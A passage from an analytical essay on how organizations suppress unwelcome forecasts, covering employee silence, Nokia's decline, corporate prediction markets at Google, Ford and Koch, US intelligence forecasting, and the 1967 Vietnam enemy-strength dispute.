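Interviews with employees get closer to real careers, although they depend on people's accounts of their own silence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some also thought that speaking up would make no difference. The 85% figure doesn't show how often employees stayed silent, since someone who recalled one such occasion may have spoken frankly for years. The concerns also included matters other than forecasts, such as pay and colleagues' performance.

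In *Implicit Voice Theories*, James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) studied the unspoken rules that lead people to censor themselves. Employees commonly believed they should not criticize work the boss might feel attached to, speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in public. They also expected speaking up to damage their careers. The researchers argued that people take these rules for granted, so an employee may follow them even under a boss who has never punished anyone.

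The rule about solid data especially discourages forecasts. An engineer who thinks a component has a 30% chance of failing may have only experience and a few odd test results to support that estimate. By the time the data are solid, the component may already have failed.

### Small changes at every level

Even people who report bad news may soften it a little, and small changes can add up. If an engineer thinks a launch has a 50% chance of failing, and each of four managers cuts the figure by a fifth before passing it on, the last manager will report a chance of about 20%.

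| Who reports | Reported risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Engineer | 50% |
| Team leader | 40% |
| Project manager | 32% |
| Department head | 25.6% |
| Vice-president | 20.5% |

Each manager could defend the change. The team leader may think the engineer is always gloomy, for instance, and the project manager may be counting on extra testers. But if the company postpones any launch with a risk above 25%, it will go ahead with this one, although nobody told a large lie. The executives can't correct the figure by scaling it back up, because they don't know whether it is an unaltered 20% or a 50% that four people have lowered.

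This problem also appears in software companies' status reports. In *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, Snow and Keil (2002) modelled how these reports go wrong when project managers misjudge how a project is going, shade that judgment when reporting it, or both. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers and found that they biased their reports 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to make them too optimistic as too pessimistic. The researchers estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate, because pessimistic shading cancelled out the manager's misjudgment. These estimates depend on the model and on how candidly managers described their own bias.

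The survey also suggests that the invented example is unusually bad, because all four managers in it understate the risk. Suppose instead that they behave like the managers in the survey, cutting the reported risk by a fifth 40% of the time, raising it by a fifth 20% of the time and otherwise passing it on unchanged. If they act independently, a 50% risk will reach the top as about 42% on average, and all four will cut it in only about one in 40 reports. A long chain of managers distorts a forecast far more when they all have the same reason to sound optimistic.

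### Fear at Nokia

Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, may have been such a company. It sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, but about a third in 2010, and it later sold its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts. It concludes that fear kept accurate information about the company's software from its top managers.

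Nokia's market researchers had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised the lack of a touch screen at every meeting of the executive group. But the top managers misjudged how quickly their own staff could produce a competing phone. They were afraid of Apple, Google and the stock market, and pressed middle managers for faster results. The middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of rival units, so they promised what the top managers wanted.

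Several people described how they softened or withheld bad news. One middle manager recalled a supervisor's order to move the points on a chart to make progress look better before showing it to executives. Another manager's unit kept quiet about an expected delay because people there thought a different unit would fall behind first and could be blamed for the lost time. A third manager knew it would be better to report problems early but compared doing so to going to the dentist. Many of these people did not describe carefully calculating their self-interest, although fear and self-interest would have led them to say much the same things.

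The reports therefore always described products as a month or two from being ready, one top manager recalled, even though they arrived one or two years late. This discouraged executives from starting any improvement that would take six months, because they thought it would cause a long delay. Nokia's first touch-screen phone came out in 2008, about a year and a half late. A top manager called the N97, Nokia's intended answer to the iPhone in 2009, a "total fiasco" in quality.

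Some warnings did get through. A senior manager working on a new operating system said that staff had warned top managers of a delay of six months or a year and had been told to run faster. Another said that colleagues always promised to meet impossible requests, and that the company cut the responsibilities of those who refused. Even a veteran who had earned millions and spoke bluntly to executives was sidelined. A top manager acknowledged the danger: "If you were too negative, it would be your head on the block." Middle managers may therefore have kept quiet partly because they had seen what happened to those who spoke up.

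The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. Middle managers had a reason to remember doubts they had been too frightened to voice, and top managers had a reason to say that their staff had misled them, since that would excuse them for not foreseeing the failure. Vuori and Huy tried to limit such distortions by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against documents. They found some evidence of fear from the time, including a 2007 newspaper article about frightened employees joining unions and personal notes written between 2005 and 2007. Top managers also made unflattering admissions, such as calling the pressure they put on software staff "insane".

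The researchers sent a summary to 331 former managers and invited them to disagree. Only 37 replied, and all but three of them confirmed the main findings, but we don't know whether the rest would have agreed. The evidence that Nokia's managers were afraid is stronger than the evidence that they had privately made accurate forecasts, because the evidence for the forecasts is mostly what people remembered believing.

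Other researchers attribute Nokia's decline more to its technology decisions. Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 former executives and industry experts for *The curse of agility*. They argued that Nokia kept its ageing Symbian operating system too long, tried to use it for cheap phones, powerful smartphones and secure business phones at once, and abandoned a promising replacement too soon. They also criticized explanations that work backwards from a company's failure to its managers' emotions, and warned that all research on Nokia remains tentative until historians can see the company's archives.

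The two accounts are partly compatible, since executives who believed Symbian was nearly fixed had a reason to keep it. One consultant told Lamberg and colleagues that a group of staff had realized by 2003 that developing Symbian was too cumbersome. But accurate schedules might not have saved Nokia, because an executive who knew the software was two years behind would still have had to choose between cheap phones and powerful ones, and could have chosen wrongly.

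Fear also doesn't explain why Apple did so well, because Steve Jobs had a reputation for terrifying his managers too. Vuori and Huy suggested that the difference was what the executives could check for themselves. Jobs spent part of every day for six months helping refine the iPhone's display, so his staff could hardly have misled him about its progress. Nokia's top managers admitted that none of them really understood software, so when middle managers showed them a prototype, they had to take the middle managers' word for how close it was to working.

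## What happened when companies let employees bet on managers' targets?

A prediction market might get around the fear that distorted Nokia's schedules, because employees can bet on a delay anonymously instead of telling a boss. Koleman Strumpf wrote in his introduction to the special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets that over a hundred companies had run internal markets by 2009. He expected managers who control the flow of information to lobby hard against any market that threatened their role. Most of the markets researchers have studied produced good forecasts, yet most companies soon gave them up. It is much harder to establish that managers' opposition was the reason.

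### Google, Ford and Koch

The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), analysed trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an American oil-refining and basic materials conglomerate. Bo Cowgill had helped create Google's market while working there, so he had some stake in its reputation.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
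| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | The company's quarterly goals | Weekly car sales and proposed features | Economic data, commodity prices and politics |
| Rewards | A raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

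Google came closest to letting staff bet against their managers. Every quarter it set measurable goals, such as launching a product by a certain date or reaching a certain number of users. Employees could bet on more than 60% of the company-wide goals, and the prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website. Google advised its staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. A price of 65 cents therefore matched the company's own expectations, and only a much lower price was a dissenting forecast.

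Ford ran one set of markets on the weekly sales of particular models and another on whether focus groups would like features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Koch's traders bet on outside events that affected its business, including unemployment and the price of spandex in China, rather than on the company's own projects.

### Comparisons with the experts

Ford employs specialists to forecast sales, and plans its purchasing and production around their forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the specialists' forecasts for six models over 13 weeks with the market prices just before each forecast came out. Very few traders could see the official forecasts, so most could not have copied them. The market's mean squared error was about 25% lower than the specialists'. Because this measure squares each error, the market's typical error was about 14% smaller.

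The Ford result had a p-value of 0.104, meaning that if the two methods were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually want that figure below one in twenty, so the result is suggestive at best. Ford would also have lost information by relying on the market alone, because the specialists knew things that the traders did not. The combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the specialists' forecast more than half as much weight as the market's.

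Google had no official forecasts to compare with its markets, but it had its product managers' opinions. Before opening a market on the number of Gmail users, for example, the organizers asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible results into five equally likely ranges. The middle of those ranges shows what the manager expected. On the first day of trading, the market's mean squared error was already 27% lower than the managers', a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. In a similar comparison at Koch, the market's advantage was 8% or 9%.

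The product managers may have prepared their ranges less carefully than Ford's specialists prepared an official forecast, which would make Google's market look better by comparison. The Google comparison also covered only demand for the company's products. The study had no expert forecasts to compare with the markets on deadlines, so it doesn't show whether employees predicted ship dates better than the managers who promised them.

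The published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), keeps the 25% figure in its abstract but calls Koch "Firm X". The draft's abstract reported a bias towards optimism at both Google and Ford, but the published abstract mentions it only at Google. The evidence for optimism at Ford was harder to interpret because an optimist there always had to buy a contract, so the researchers could not tell optimism from a general preference for buying.

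Two earlier trials were much smaller. According to a review quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard's market on printer sales and Siemens's market on a software deadline each had between 20 and 60 traders, who bet real money with a subsidy from the company. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott found that the market beat the official forecast in six cases out of eight. A method no better than the official forecast would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven. The Siemens traders correctly predicted that their project would be late, but this was only one project, and traders who always expected delays would also have been right.

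Microsoft had more experience with deadlines. Berg listed twelve schedule markets in six product groups and reported that the outcome with the highest price usually happened. When it didn't, one of the neighbouring outcomes usually did. This is a good record on a fairly lenient test, since a forecast could miss by a whole range of dates and still count as close.

### Optimism inside the project team

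Google's deadline markets were less impressive. The study's estimates imply that when a contract on a project finishing on time traded at 50 cents, it paid about 25 cents on average. An executive who took the price at face value would have thought the project twice as likely to finish on time as it was. The price would still have been a warning, since it was below the 65% that Google aimed for, but far too mild a one.

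This estimate comes from only 38 markets. The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as experienced traders learned to bet against it and unsuccessful ones stopped trading. A company that tried such a market for a single quarter might have seen only the bad early forecasts.

Members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than other traders to bet on the project's success. They made no clear profit from their inside knowledge. The better forecasts came from programmers and from staff at Google's two largest offices, who knew the company well but mostly had no connection with the project.

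Team members may have been trying to make their projects look healthy, since executives could see the prices. They may also have believed in their bets. Two findings favour sincere optimism, at least for the company as a whole. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes briefly traded three or four cents higher, though employees would have had no more reason than usual to impress their managers. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also unusually optimistic about deadlines, perhaps because they had not yet learned that Google's goals were not predictions.

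This makes it harder to believe that the people doing the work usually know the truth and their managers hide it. At Google, a manager who asked only the project team would have gotten an optimistic answer, even if nobody on the team was afraid. People elsewhere in the company had a more accurate forecast, but the manager had no particular reason to ask them.

### How managers responded

One Google executive took an unwelcome forecast well. For six quarters in a row, the company had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive to lead an important new project, and bettors had given the goal poor odds. The executive told a company-wide meeting that employees had seen the failure coming, and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the team, decided more precisely what kind of candidate it wanted, and made the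 hire that quarter.

This shows that the owner of a target can accept a public forecast of failure without losing face. But after six failures, everyone already knew that the goal was in trouble, so the executive had little left to hide. It would be much harder to admit that a flagship product will be late while customers still expect it on time. We also can't be sure that the market caused the change. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals got markets, to test whether the markets improved results, but they calculated that even Google had too few goals for the test to detect a realistic effect.

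A forecast can also look bad because someone responded well to it. Suppose traders gave the hire a 20% chance, and the executive changed the plan in response and made the hire. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though it had helped the company make the hire.

Ford acted on unwelcome forecasts too. In 2011, it announced that it had decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier because of the trading in its features market. That market was the least accurate in the study, but its traders erred by overrating features with lukewarm support. If even they doubted that customers wanted a vacuum cleaner, Ford could be fairly confident in dropping it. There is no sign that anyone's career depended on the vacuum cleaner, so the forecast was easy to accept.

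In the draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz also write that they knew of four other companies where senior management had asked for a market to be closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of these projects, which they could not name, later became a "high-profile debacle" that they expected most readers to have heard of.

These are the most direct reports of suppression in the research on company markets. In each case, employees made the forecast before the outcome, and management knew about it and acted against it. We lack evidence that the forecasts were better founded than the official ones. One project ended in a debacle, which suggests that the traders had noticed a real problem, but the draft omits how the other three turned out. It also omits dates, prices and documents, so nobody else can check the accounts.

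One explanation the researchers offered for management's behaviour is that chief executives may prefer that nobody can measure a project's quality until it reaches customers, especially if they expect it to disappoint. This fits Hanson's idea that managers want to be able to say nobody could have known. Another is that top management may already have known about the problems, so the market mainly spread the news to everyone else and perhaps discouraged them. In that case, closing it would have hidden the forecast from staff but not from the people deciding what to do.

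Companies may also have limited or abandoned their markets for legal reasons. If a market shows that a company's most important project is about to fail, the traders may have inside information about its shares. The company might have to restrict employees' share dealing or tell investors about the problem early. Google avoided markets on advertising revenue and other goals that were especially relevant to its share price. Legal worries could explain why some companies limited their markets, but they are a weaker reason for abandoning the forecast altogether, since a company could have let a small group keep trading in confidence.

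### The risk of sabotage

Managers can also reasonably object that an employee who has bet on a delay gains if the project is late, and may be able to make it late. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled traders who can work to help or harm the project they have bet on. In the model, optimists bet on success and then help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and then harm it, so some of their effort cancels out.

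In a version of the model with two equally cautious traders, each trader's effort depends on the gap between their estimate and the market price. Suppose the optimist gives the project a 50% chance and the pessimist gives it 10%. The model then produces a price of 25 cents, which is 25 points from the optimist's estimate and 15 from the pessimist's, so the optimist works harder for the project than the pessimist works against it, and the betting helps overall. If the price is above 50 cents, the betting does net harm. In this model, sabotage is therefore a poor reason to close a market that predicts failure, because betting does net harm to the projects that traders expect to succeed.

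The model assumes that helping a project is as easy as harming it. Strumpf disagreed because an employee can ruin a project far more easily than rescue one. Microsoft's managers similarly worried that one person might be able to push a project into a later range of dates. But Google's prizes came to only $25 to $100 a quarter for each active trader, and few people would risk their jobs for that. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure how often sabotage happens, and left that to later research.

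### The case that the markets weren't worth having

Yagudin and colleagues make the fullest case for a less sinister explanation. In a 2021 report for Upstart, an American lending company considering prediction markets, they advised against using them except in limited ways. They run a forecasting consultancy, so they had some interest in recommending alternatives, but their objections are practical and a company could check them.

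Staff time is the most obvious cost. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs between $1,000 and $40,000. The report's rough estimate for the staff time spent on Google's market was $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. About a third of Google's markets were on frivolous subjects, which the organizers included to attract traders.

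Useful questions are also hard to find. Employees must know something relevant, management must be unsure what to do, and the question must have an answer that nobody can dispute later. An accurate sales forecast may not help anyone sell more, and a forecast of delay may be no use if the team is already doing everything it can to catch up. Berg described the same difficulty at Microsoft, where nobody was interested in the market when a project was on time and nobody had time for it when the project was late.

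Even a good question may attract too few informed traders. Most employees have no basis for betting on most subjects, and many are not used to thinking in probabilities. The markets can also harm morale, because they turn colleagues into winners and losers and give some of them a reason to hope that a project fails. Finally, even if a market made a company's decisions 20% better, executives might not notice the improvement and might drop the market after a trial.

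Yagudin and colleagues were "much more sure" that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than they were about any explanation. They listed Hanson's view, that the markets expose hypocrisy and remove excuses, as one possibility. Like Kling in his point about competition, they also argued that if the markets had proved highly useful at one company, others would probably have heard about it, because employees change jobs.

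The practical objections partly overlap with the threat to managers, because a forecast's value depends on whether anyone will act on it. Suppose a market costs $20,000 in staff time, and each change of plan it prompts saves $150,000. If executives change their plans after one forecast in five, a market saves $30,000 on average, which more than covers its cost, but if they do so after only one in ten, it saves $15,000, which doesn't. A manager who has already decided to ignore unwelcome forecasts can therefore truthfully say that the market isn't worth its cost.

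Berg reported that some schedule markets had undermined management and "were not considered productive", but he did not say who made that judgment. If it was the managers whom the markets had undermined, it is poor evidence that the markets were useless. It is better evidence if it came from someone with no stake in the schedule.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) argues more broadly that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with almost no evidence that it has improved decisions. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, for about a year, and so had no obvious reason to belittle the skill. One reader replied that they had consulted prediction markets on nuclear war when deciding how many emergency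 supplies to keep at Lighthaven, a conference venue, and when to evacuate it. Abramovitch found this interesting but did not change position.

Dan Schwarz reaches a partly similar conclusion in *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (Asterisk, 2026). He created Google's current internal market and later worked for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Schwarz writes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions.

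Both articles are mainly about public forecasts, so they offer little evidence about what employees know. They are still relevant because institutions have mostly ignored these forecasts too, even though a public forecast of a disease or a new technology usually doesn't embarrass a particular manager. Accuracy alone evidently doesn't create demand. But while low demand might explain why institutions neglect a public forecasting website, it can't explain why somebody would bother to close a market that their own staff are using.

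### Which explanation fits which company?

Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) publicized the study of Google, Ford and Koch. Hanson objected that this depended on what "worked" meant, pointing out in a comment reported by Information Transfer Economics (2015) that the companies had discontinued their markets. Which markets lasted longest can help show why companies dropped them. If companies drop markets that threaten the owners of targets, then markets on oil prices or other firms' earnings should outlast markets on the company's own deadlines. If the markets aren't worth the trouble, the harmless ones should disappear too.

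Microsoft's finance groups ran markets that posed no threat to managers, on subjects such as retail sales and another company's earnings, but Berg reported that early adopters had not made markets part of their business after the first trials. People who already had financial forecasts usually saw no need for better ones, and traders often knew little beyond what those forecasts already included. Sales staff resisted new methods that would not directly increase sales. These reasons are convincing for finance and sales but less so for schedules, where Berg said that existing forecasts were usually inaccurate and that employees took part eagerly.

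Google's first market ended after its main advocates left the company. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, nobody really knew what to do with it either. Employees started a second market in 2020, during the uncertainty of the pandemic, which would be surprising if Google's managers had closed the first one out of fear. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with its collaboration with researchers at the California Institute of Technology. The official sales forecasters may have been glad, but there is no evidence that they helped end the market.

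Koch's market fits the threat explanation better. It didn't cover the company's own targets, and it ran for almost five years, much longer than the others in the study. But it had other advantages. A senior manager in strategic planning had started it, all but one of the people invited took part, and commodity prices directly affected Koch's business. The manager wanted to teach colleagues to think in probabilities and face their mistakes, so the market could be useful even when its forecasts didn't change any decisions.

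| Case | How it ended | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed companies | Senior management closed or limited markets that had forecast problems | An owner shutting out a threat, though legal worries may explain some of the cases |
| Microsoft's finance and sales markets | Groups did not continue after trials | A tool nobody needed |
| Google's first market | It lapsed after its advocates left | A tool nobody needed enough to maintain |
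| Hewlett-Packard's sales market | It apparently lapsed when the academic collaboration ended | Probably a tool nobody needed enough to maintain |
| Microsoft's schedule markets, including the one that somebody closed early | Some embarrassed management, and groups did not continue | Either explanation, or both |
| The household lubricant maker's trial | The head of sales ignored accurate results | Either explanation, or both |
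| Siemens, Ford and Koch | No reason on record | Unknown |

The table probably understates how often the two explanations overlap. Berg noticed that a company might not repeat a controversial market, while an uncontroversial one might end for lack of interest. The questions that attract informed traders and could change a decision are often the ones that could embarrass whoever made it. A company that avoids those questions will be left with markets that really are of little use, and anyone who reviews the trial will find plenty of evidence that the company didn't need them.

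AI forecasts may provide a better test of whether cost or the threat to managers was the main obstacle to internal prediction markets. Schwarz, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, expects people to ask chatbots about the future instead of consulting prediction markets. An AI system needs no prizes or crowd of traders, so it would remove many of the costs that Yagudin and colleagues describe, although it would still need access to what employees know. If companies start recording AI forecasts of their own deadlines, cost was probably the main obstacle. The threat to managers will look like the better explanation if companies use AI to predict oil prices but avoid forecasting their managers' ship dates.

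## How have intelligence agencies treated forecasts that contradicted the official estimate?

The US intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market for about ten years, twice as long as Koch did. It opened in 2010 on their classified computer network, where some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts of world events. They traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report one insider's estimate that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

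Those finished reports are intelligence agencies' official forecasts. Several analysts and their managers usually have to agree on the wording, and an agency's standing with ministers or a president depends on how much they trust the reports.

### Was the market better than the reports?

Two researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, and posted each one as a question on the market. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had five experienced analysts read them and estimate the probability each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the reports' implied probabilities were 42 points away.

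The traders had more recent news, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was no larger for the questions with the longest delays. The lead shrank only slightly when the five readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, which brought the average error down to 39 points.

A critic who reanalysed the data argued that it was too soon to say the market was better. The five readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these correlated strongly with the probabilities they then attributed to it. Their own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194 and were about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. It would be odd if the government's chosen specialists had done so much worse than five colleagues who knew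 less about each subject. The critic thought some of the error probably came from the difficulty of turning an entire report into a single number. The traders could also choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts have to answer what policymakers ask.

The comparison doesn't establish that the market knew more than the analysts did, but it does show how hard it is to score an official forecast written in words. For 83 of the questions, at least two people read the report and estimated the probability it implied. On 22 of these, their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart. If one reader thinks a report implies a 20% chance of war and another thinks it implies 70%, its writers can defend it whether or not war breaks out. The vague wording protects the owners of the forecast, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

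The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid for a public forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. A team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock won it. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock (2015), the best amateurs did 30% better than professional intelligence officers who could see classified information. Tetlock also said that senior intelligence officials had opposed the project and that younger staff had pushed it through. This is the winner's account, but it fits what happened afterwards. The agencies circulated the team's training materials, yet nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the winning method's forecasts in a finished report.

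### Why analysts rarely used the market

In 2021 and 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. Half had worked in government for 12 years or more. Each person could give several explanations.

| Explanation | Share who gave it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the market, and no office was responsible for it |
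| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and policymakers did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts had no time to learn a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

Much of what the researchers counted as bureaucratic politics was ordinary neglect. No agency was responsible for introducing new methods across the intelligence community, and as one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took charge of the prediction market for a while and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a finished system. The market shut down, and that did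 not require any of these people to feel threatened by a forecast.

Other interviewees described a threat. One called the market "disruptive" because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Another could understand why mid-level officials would be apprehensive about a system that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". A third said analysts fear being second-guessed, and two more called middle managers risk-averse. These remarks support Hanson's idea that experts avoid scoring because it could damage their authority. But the interviewees were mostly explaining other people's behaviour, and the 60% figure combines those who blamed fear with those who blamed neglect.

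Even analysts who don't fear a prediction market may avoid it, because accuracy does little for their careers. Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, described from inside the CIA how most intelligence agencies promote analysts for mastering accepted methods rather than for accurate forecasts. Such an analyst has little to gain from citing a market that agrees with the report, and has to explain the difference if the market disagrees.

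Bobby W. also defended the traditional report. Analysts can forecast well when current trends continue, and they can describe the conditions that make an upheaval likely, but nobody can reliably say when it will come. They therefore help policymakers more by explaining a foreign government's interests and the ways a crisis could develop. The study of 99 forecasts contains some evidence for this. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the new forecast was more accurate. The readers had apparently learned something from the report's explanation that its conclusion left out.

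Policymakers may also have had no use for the numbers. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) gives an example from a trial at the US State Department. The bureau responsible for drug enforcement had to decide how much to spend on clearing coca fields by hand in Colombia, which had suspended aerial spraying. Outside forecasters thought Colombia was unlikely to resume spraying before August 2018. The bureau already thought so, and the official in charge of its programmes in the region said the forecast therefore had little effect. The official added that a high probability of renewed spraying would probably have led the bureau to spend less on manual clearance, but the trial didn't test this because the forecasters agreed with the bureau.

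Simple ignorance mattered too. One analyst did not know the market was valuable and had assumed its users were bored people "who did not have an actual job".

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the difference between 60% and 48% is three people. The researchers found interviewees through their contacts in forecasting and academic research, so every interviewee already knew about the market or the tournament. The main question was how to make future forecasting projects last, which encourages people to talk about budgets and sponsors. Someone who had avoided the market for fear of being scored might not have said so, even anonymously.

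On this evidence, the intelligence agencies' prediction market was more like Google's first market than the ones that senior managers closed at four unnamed companies. No one has reported that an agency shut it down because of a particular forecast. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council later announced that it would try another forecasting platform. The council's leaders would have had little reason to do that if they had seen the first as a danger. The market was also easy to tolerate because few analysts consulted it. Agencies faced a harder choice when one of their own people insisted on an estimate that contradicted the official one.

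### Vietnam, 1967

The US military command in Vietnam (MACV) measured its progress partly by the size of the enemy. Its official count, the order of battle, covered North Vietnamese and Viet Cong soldiers, guerrillas, part-time village militias and political officials. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who began working on Vietnam in August 1965, told an LBJ Library interviewer (1984) that the dispute over this total was about which people in South Vietnam to count as enemies.

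The dispute began with captured Viet Cong records, which listed 11,000 members in Phu Yen province, where the CIA had estimated 1,400 communists. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* describes a memorandum, circulated on 22 August 1966, in which Adams argued that the national total could be 200,000 too low. A CIA review of a biography of Adams adds that many analysts in the agency and the military agreed. If they were right, the enemy could sustain its heavy losses from casualties and desertion, and the United States would need many more soldiers under the troop ratios the government used in its planning.

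In September 1967, the agencies met in Saigon to agree on a figure for enemy strength in a joint estimate. MACV refused to accept a total above 300,000. In cables quoted in a CIA history by Harold Ford, a former agency officer, the officials responsible for the official figure explained why. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a "gloomy conclusion" from a higher number. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win control of the countryside, had warned that an increase would suggest the United States was failing to wear the enemy down. According to George Allen, a CIA analyst, Komer told the agency's chief negotiator over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

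The negotiator, George Carver, argued for a much higher total for three days and then gave way. The two sides agreed on 249,000, with a separate figure of 85,000 for political officials and no figure for the part-time militias. The estimate that the agencies published in November was lower still, with 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or 208,000 at most. The new table left out whole categories of people counted in the previous year's estimate of 285,000 to 305,000, so a busy reader would have wrongly concluded that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 people. The agencies explained this in the text and acknowledged that the enemy's entire organization was considerably larger, but they put the smaller numbers at the front. Adams told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, that the true total was probably more than half a million.

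A week later, the American commander, General William Westmoreland, said in a speech in Washington that the enemy was "certainly losing". At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and bases throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The CIA then prepared a new total of 480,000 to 615,000. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, General Earle Wheeler objected that this was about twice the agreed figure and rested on essentially the same evidence. If he was right about the evidence, the CIA had most of the grounds for the higher figure before the attack.

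Defenders of the agreement had a reasonable case. Carver argued that the enemy could not follow up the Tet attacks, so the agreed figures must have been roughly right. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis, called the evidence for the higher total "spongy" and thought it would have been intellectually dishonest to insist on it. MACV's officers also said that part-time militias had little military value. It may be sensible to leave out people who guard a village at night when estimating how many troops could attack a city. In another CIA account, MACV's definition is reasonable for the combat threat but too narrow for the insurgency as a whole.

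But a disagreement over definitions doesn't explain why the total had to stay below a ceiling. If MACV had objected only to mixing militias with soldiers, it could have listed the militias separately, as it did with the political officials. The historian Edwin Moïse rejects the view that definitions caused the dispute. He points to military intelligence officers who said their superiors had pressured them into compiling estimates they did not believe. By Allen's account, even Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 limit in Saigon, later admitted that "of course" he had not believed it, but it was "the command position".

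This is strong evidence of suppression. Adams put the dissenting estimate in writing well before the offensive, and MACV's leaders knew about it but kept it out of the official count because of how it would look. The case is weakest on the quality of the estimate. Adams had better grounds than MACV for his estimate of the overall size of the enemy's organization, but the evidence on part-time members was thin, and nobody could say how much they added to its fighting strength.

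The CIA's leaders contributed to the result even though they had no stake in MACV's number. Helms had told Carver to reach an agreed figure and later said that it "didn't mean a damn" which one. He was already arguing with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he needed the military's cooperation on other subjects. Some participants remembered a cable in which Helms ordered Carver to give in. Carver denied receiving any orders, and Helms said in 1992 that he did not recall sending such a cable.

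It is also unclear how much the missing numbers mattered. Moïse criticizes a 1982 television documentary on the dispute for giving the impression that President Johnson did not know things he seems to have known. Adams was also counting people, not predicting an attack. The CIA's Saigon station came closer to a prediction on 8 December 1967, when it reported that captured documents called for coordinated attacks throughout the country and that the war was probably nearing a turning point. A week later, Carver told the White House that this was not the agency's considered view, because some of the station's assumptions looked questionable from Washington. The White House therefore received the forecast along with a reason to discount it. Carver may have been protecting the estimate he had just negotiated, or he may simply have disagreed with the station.

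### Iraq, 2002

Adams's number never appeared in the table. Thirty-five years later, the agencies printed a dissent in the official estimate, but it had little effect.

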